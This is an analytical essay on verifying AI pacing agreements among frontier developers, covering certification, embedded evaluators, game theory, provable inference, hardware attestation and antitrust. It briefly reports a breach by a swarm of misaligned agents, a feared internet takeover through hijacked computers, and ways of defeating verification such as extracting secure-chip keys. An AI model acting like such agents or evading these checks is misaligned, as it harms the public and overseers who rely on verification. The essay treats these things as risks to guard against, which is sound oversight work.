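A government certifier, unlike a private auditor, should be able to decide how dangerous a product is. Boeing's own rating of MCAS meant that the strictest rules never applied, and an AI developer can escape closer checks in the same way by judging its model to be below a threshold. Executive Order 14409 improves on the FAA's approach by giving this decision to the NSA's director, but only for cyber capabilities and only for developers that volunteer.

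The certifier also needs to hear about changes and consider how they affect the whole system. Some FAA staff knew that MCAS had become more powerful, but the people judging its safety did not. For AI, one agency might test a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks while another reviews its safeguards, without either learning that the developer has since given the model access to new tools. Someone at the certifier should therefore be responsible for the whole system, and a certificate should lapse after a material change, much as Brundage and colleagues propose for audit findings.

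Congress changed the delegation rules in December 2020. The FAA must now approve the individual employees who act for it, companies may not interfere with their work, and manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information about systems such as MCAS. An AI certifier could apply the same protections to the developer's staff who run official tests. It could also set conditions for suspending a certificate in advance, so officials would not have to improvise after an accident while the developer urged them to wait.

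Aviation already had a rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, and if Boeing and the FAA had rated the hazard from MCAS correctly, that rule would have forbidden the design. An AI certifier has no comparable rule for a model's goals. It could certify today that classifiers cover every route to a model, or that a developer's security meets a published level, because inspectors can check both. If it certified that a frontier model was safe, it would rely mostly on the developer's own account of the danger, as the FAA relied on Boeing's account of MCAS.

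## Could verification let rivals promise what none will promise alone?

Frontier developers could agree on limits without waiting for a government certifier if each could tell whether the others were complying. In June 2026, Anthropic wrote that it would expect to slow down or pause if its leading competitors did the same and could prove it (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Appendix A of Anthropic's policy already contains three conditional promises of this kind.

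### Promises that depend on rivals

| Scenario | What Anthropic promises | What it would have to know |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic is in the lead with a highly capable model | To delay development and deployment as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead | That no competitor will soon have such a model |
| Competitors have strong safety measures | To match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and to delay as needed until it can | Who has such a model or soon will, and that every one of them can make a strong argument that the risk is contained |
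| One competitor has a better safeguard | To make a significant effort to match it, without necessarily delaying anything | That the safeguard is a significant improvement on its own, and that copying it would cost Anthropic no more than it cost the competitor |

The first promise requires clear evidence that no other developer is close. Companies announce models when they release them, so public information mostly describes what a rival finished months ago. Amodei himself says that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so it is hard to see how Anthropic could now be confident that it has no close rival.

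The second requires evidence about every relevant competitor, so one secretive company can keep it from applying. If there were five such competitors and Anthropic had an independent 80 percent chance of getting strong evidence about each, it would get strong evidence about all five only about a third of the time. The evidence must also support a claim about the models' goals, which current methods may be unable to establish.

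The third promise is the weakest of the three, but it is much easier to trigger because a competitor can publish a method and Anthropic can try it.

None of the three promises requires Anthropic to delay if several companies have highly capable models and one of them has poor safeguards, or if Anthropic can't find out whether that is the case. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, but that is a statement of intent. Better information about rivals would make the existing promises bind more often without changing their wording.

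### Amodei's plan

The plan in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) relies mainly on embedded evaluators for such information. Amodei gave two reasons for slowing down: AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the Hugging Face breach had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers. By "pacing" he means giving companies enough time to align and safeguard their models, with outsiders confirming that they did. He does not mean halting training.

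The plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order. First, every frontier developer admits embedded evaluators. Second, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Third, democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei calls the first step the key to making any commitment on pace verifiable.

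A company that slows down has to believe that its competitors are slowing down too, and their own reports are poor evidence. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's admission about Anthropic's reports, which run to hundreds of pages: "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". An evaluator working alongside a company's staff could see whether a training run had started. *Will the AI labs let inspectors in?* (Ough, 2026) reports that, under the pledge, evaluators could publish key findings about risks, incidents and practices, and say what access they had been refused. Both competitors and the public could read those findings. Sam Altman and Elon Musk expressed support within hours.

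Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that banks admit supervisors, Amodei's precedent, because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Without such enforcement, he expects the industry to capture its evaluators, and he compares the arrangement to the accounting firm Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron. He also thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and that the company would revise them if they got in its way. The lack of enforcement is a serious problem for an agreement on pace, because a company is most tempted to expel its evaluators just when it is about to break the agreement. Expelling them would at least alert the other companies.

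Another difficulty is deciding what the evaluators should measure. METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration ranged from about 1.3 to 3 times, which is too imprecise for an agreement to enforce a speed limit. Specific actions are easier to check, such as whether a company waited 60 days before using a new model in its research.

In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, disagrees with Amodei's idea of blocking models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety. He prefers a cap on the computing power that companies spend on AI research. An evaluator can count computing power, while deciding whether safety has improved enough involves contested judgements. But the evaluator would have to see how a company divides that power between different kinds of work, and Anthropic dropped a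 similar check during METR's assessment.

Companies could also fully keep an agreement and still gain little time. Lifland's group estimated the effect of a 60- to 90-day wait that starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement in a model, which he calls a generous assumption. In the median forecast, the wait delays full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic's 14-day wait, if the company kept it up throughout, would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The six-week delay to pretraining gains only two or three days, perhaps slightly more. The forecasts are very uncertain, but on these figures the terms of an agreement seem to matter at least as much as whether anyone can check compliance.

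### A small game

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' situation to the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither defected than if both did. A version with invented payoffs shows what verification can and can't change. Companies A and B each choose to restrain themselves or race. Each cell gives A's payoff first.

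| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B. So both race and get 1 each, when they could have had 3 each by both holding back.

Now add a checker who catches a cheat early with probability *p*. Once caught, the cheat loses its advantage because the other company goes back to racing, so it gets only 1. The average payoff from racing against a restrained rival is then

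1 × *p* + 4 × (1 − *p*) = 4 − 3*p*.

Restraint still yields 3, so it is the best reply to restraint when 3 > 4 − 3*p*, that is, when *p* is more than one third. An agreement can therefore be worth keeping even if the checker misses more than half of all cheating.

But if A expects B to race, A gets 0 from restraint and 1 from racing, however good the checker is. Mutual racing therefore remains stable. Even if early detection let a restrained company rejoin the race in time to get 1, that company would still expect only *p* on average, which is less than 1 unless detection is certain. Two companies could keep racing for years under excellent verification, even though each would stop if it expected the other to.

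Verification lowers the trust that each company needs. If *q* is A's estimate of the chance that B will restrain itself, A's average payoff is 3*q* from restraint and *q*(4 − 3*p*) + (1 − *q*) from racing. Restraint is therefore better for A when *p* × *q* is more than one third. With a perfect checker, A has to think the chance that B will hold back is more than one third. With a checker who catches half of all cheats, that chance has to be more than two thirds.

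Public gestures can raise *q*. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI development. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wrote that the statement helps establish "common knowledge" that coordination may be needed. Anthropic's 14-day wait and Amodei's decision to admit evaluators without waiting for anyone else should have a similar effect.

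Karpf's point about fines can be added to the game. If the state fined a detected cheat heavily enough to cut its payoff from 1 to −2, the expected payoff from cheating would be 4 − 6*p*, and a one-in-six chance of detection would be enough to deter it. *p* depends on more than the evaluator's skill, because the finding has to reach the rival while there is still time to respond. An evaluator who notices 60 percent of violations but gets only half of those findings out in time produces a *p* of 30 percent, just below the one-in-three chance needed without a fine. Redactions and publication delays, which OpenAI can request from its assessors, could therefore decide whether an agreement holds.

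The game is much simpler than reality, where there are more than two companies, they choose again every month, and none of them knows its payoffs. A company that thinks it can win outright might value racing at far more than 4, and deterring it would then take a much better checker. If a company takes the danger of racing seriously, it might value racing at less than 3 and need no checker.

### Proving which model produced an answer

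A rival may doubt an evaluator as much as it doubts the company. Some technical tools would let it check certain facts for itself.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents a method called FlashProve. Inference means running a trained model to get an answer. A company using FlashProve first publishes a commitment, a kind of fingerprint that fixes the model's weights without revealing them. It can then attach a short cryptographic proof, called a zkSNARK, to an answer to show that the committed model produced it. Anyone can check the proof without seeing the weights or running the model.

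Customers could use this to detect a routing service that had secretly substituted a cheaper model. Anthropic also suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with pacing requirements. For example, an evaluator could test a model and publish its fingerprint, and outsiders could then confirm that the company was using the tested version. A company observing a waiting period could prove that a piece of research code came from an older model.

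Proving an answer is expensive, with an overhead of 70 to 95 times ordinary inference, according to *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026). (MoE, or mixture of experts, is a design in which a model uses only some of its weights for each piece of text.) No company will pay that for every answer, but it might pay for a sample. If a checker demanded proofs for one in a thousand answers, chosen at random after the company had given them, the extra cost would be about 7 to 10 percent of the company's spending on inference.

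A proof covers only the answers that somebody asks about. The company could prove that an older model wrote one program while a newer model, running on other machines, wrote ten more that nobody asked about. A fingerprint also doesn't show how the company trained the model or what the model would do in a new situation.

### Records of training

To show how it trained a model, a developer can save the model's state at regular intervals, along with the data and code used in between, and publish a fingerprint of each state during training. A checker later picks some intervals at random, reruns them and compares the results. If they match, the checker has good evidence that this training produced this model, and can estimate how much computation it took.

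Suppose a developer divides a training run into 1,000 intervals and falsifies 50 of them. A checker who reruns 60 at random has about a 96 percent chance of hitting at least one false interval, using 6 percent of the original computation. That is still expensive for the largest runs. Reruns also don't match the original exactly, because chips that carry out the same calculation in a slightly different order round the numbers differently. The checker has to tolerate small mismatches, and a clever developer might hide cheating within them. The developer may object more to sharing the weights, data and code, which the checker needs to rerun the training. A rival can't be given that access, so this method still needs a trusted checker or a sealed facility.

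The records also cover only the training that the developer admits to. Finding the rest requires counting the developer's chips. If a company owns 100,000 chips and its records account for the work of 70,000, a checker should ask what the other 30,000 were used for. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) combines the two ideas on a global scale, proposing a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the amount of computation in any training run and verify the limits by tracking AI chips.

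Records like these would be well suited to checking Anthropic's delay to pretraining, which outsiders cannot see at present. They would be less useful for checking claims about danger. Developers keep finding ways to get more capability from the same computation, so a limit on computation that held back dangerous models one year might not do so the next. Even a complete record of how a company trained a model would not show whether training gave the model dangerous goals.

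### Secure hardware

A chip can show which software it has loaded by signing a statement with a secret key that the manufacturer built into it. Anyone who trusts the manufacturer can check the signature. In principle, an operator could use such signatures to prove that a whole data centre was serving customers with an approved model and not training a new one, without revealing the weights or the customers' data.

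Nvidia already sells AI chips with a protected mode of this kind, and engineers who tested it on the H100 chip in 2024 found that it slowed typical language-model queries by less than 7 percent. It adds far less overhead than FlashProve but gives a weaker guarantee. Engineers designed it mainly for customers who rent machines from a company they only partly trust. In an agreement on pace, the party most likely to cheat owns the building and can open the machines. In October 2025, researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that an attacker with physical access and less than $1,000 of equipment could extract the secret keys from protected processors and make unprotected AI work appear protected.

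Cameras, seals and surprise visits could make such tampering much harder, but they would again require human inspectors. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommended in August 2026 that government and industry set up a consortium to test verification hardware, hold prize competitions and build one fully verifiable data centre. Secure hardware for checking an agreement between rivals is therefore still mostly at the research stage. A chip could confirm that a classifier had loaded on every machine, which would have helped with the gap on Anthropic's contractor platforms, but it could not show that the classifier would stop a determined attacker.

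### Companies and countries outside the agreement

An agreement protects its members only from one another. If a company that never signed keeps racing, the members are in the position of the restrained player who gets 0, however well they can verify each other. The six companies in the White House accord, for example, do not include Amazon or Microsoft, although both joined the White House commitments of 2023.

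Within one country, a law could bind everybody. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that the US government could already require American companies to pace their work, with little setup time, though preparation would make this cheaper and more effective. This may be feasible in practice, but the government's legal power to do it is less certain, given Just Security's argument that even a mandatory licence for releasing models would need authority from Congress.

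No American law can bind a Chinese developer. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and so would probably require an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and resume slowly if negotiations failed. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, and wants to coordinate with China on safety while keeping export controls on chips. They disagree partly about how long it will take to learn to build frontier AI systems safely, and verification can't resolve that.

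Verification between countries also has to work with much less trust. Neither government is likely to let the other's evaluators sit beside its engineers, so proofs and hardware that reveal little would be more valuable there than between two companies in San Francisco. Each side would also want to check the verification tools. Chinese officials, for example, would have reason to distrust a signature that depends on a key from an American manufacturer. The Institute for Progress proposes that the two governments use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare verification measures. It also wants American intelligence agencies to develop ways of monitoring foreign computing without the other side's cooperation. Such methods might detect a large new data centre, but it would be harder to use them to find out what was being trained there.

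### Why antitrust law gets in the way

American companies face a legal obstacle even if they solve the technical problems. The Sherman Act forbids agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but condemn a few kinds automatically, including agreements to limit output. A coordinated pause looks much like an agreement to limit output, because the companies would promise one another not to build or release new models.

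The risk depends on the design. *Coordinated Pausing* (Alaga and Schuett, 2023) proposed that when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer and the other developers pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. The paper describes four versions of this scheme, and Felstead's analysis suggests how risky each would be.

| Version | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|
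| Each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Developers agree to pause under set conditions | High, because a court might condemn the agreement automatically |
| One auditor tests every developer's models, under separate contracts, and triggers the pauses | Intermediate, because one company's failed test still limits another's output |
| The law requires developers to pause | Very low, because obeying a law is not a conspiracy |

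Appendix A probably belongs in the first row, since Anthropic made those promises alone. An agreement strong enough to work would belong in the second or third. Felstead points out that what makes a pause effective, such as verification, duties to notify the others and consequences for cheating, also proves that an agreement exists. So companies that raise *p* in the game also raise their chance of losing in court.

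Safety may not be much of a defence. In a case about engineers who had banned competitive bidding among themselves, the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition endangered the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on people outside the agreement. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, triple damages and state attorneys general who need not follow the federal government's lead. Felstead (2025) warned in an earlier paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that fear of such cases may deter even joint safety testing and information sharing.

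An exemption would remove that fear, but companies allowed to agree on a slowdown could use the same meetings to keep prices high or new competitors out. An outsider would have trouble telling whether a pause was for safety or profit. In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Felstead also opposes a general exemption. He suggests that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission, which have opened an inquiry into collaboration between competitors, explain when they would weigh a pause on its merits. A statute requiring developers to stop at set thresholds would be cleaner, but when he wrote in June he saw no sign that one was coming.
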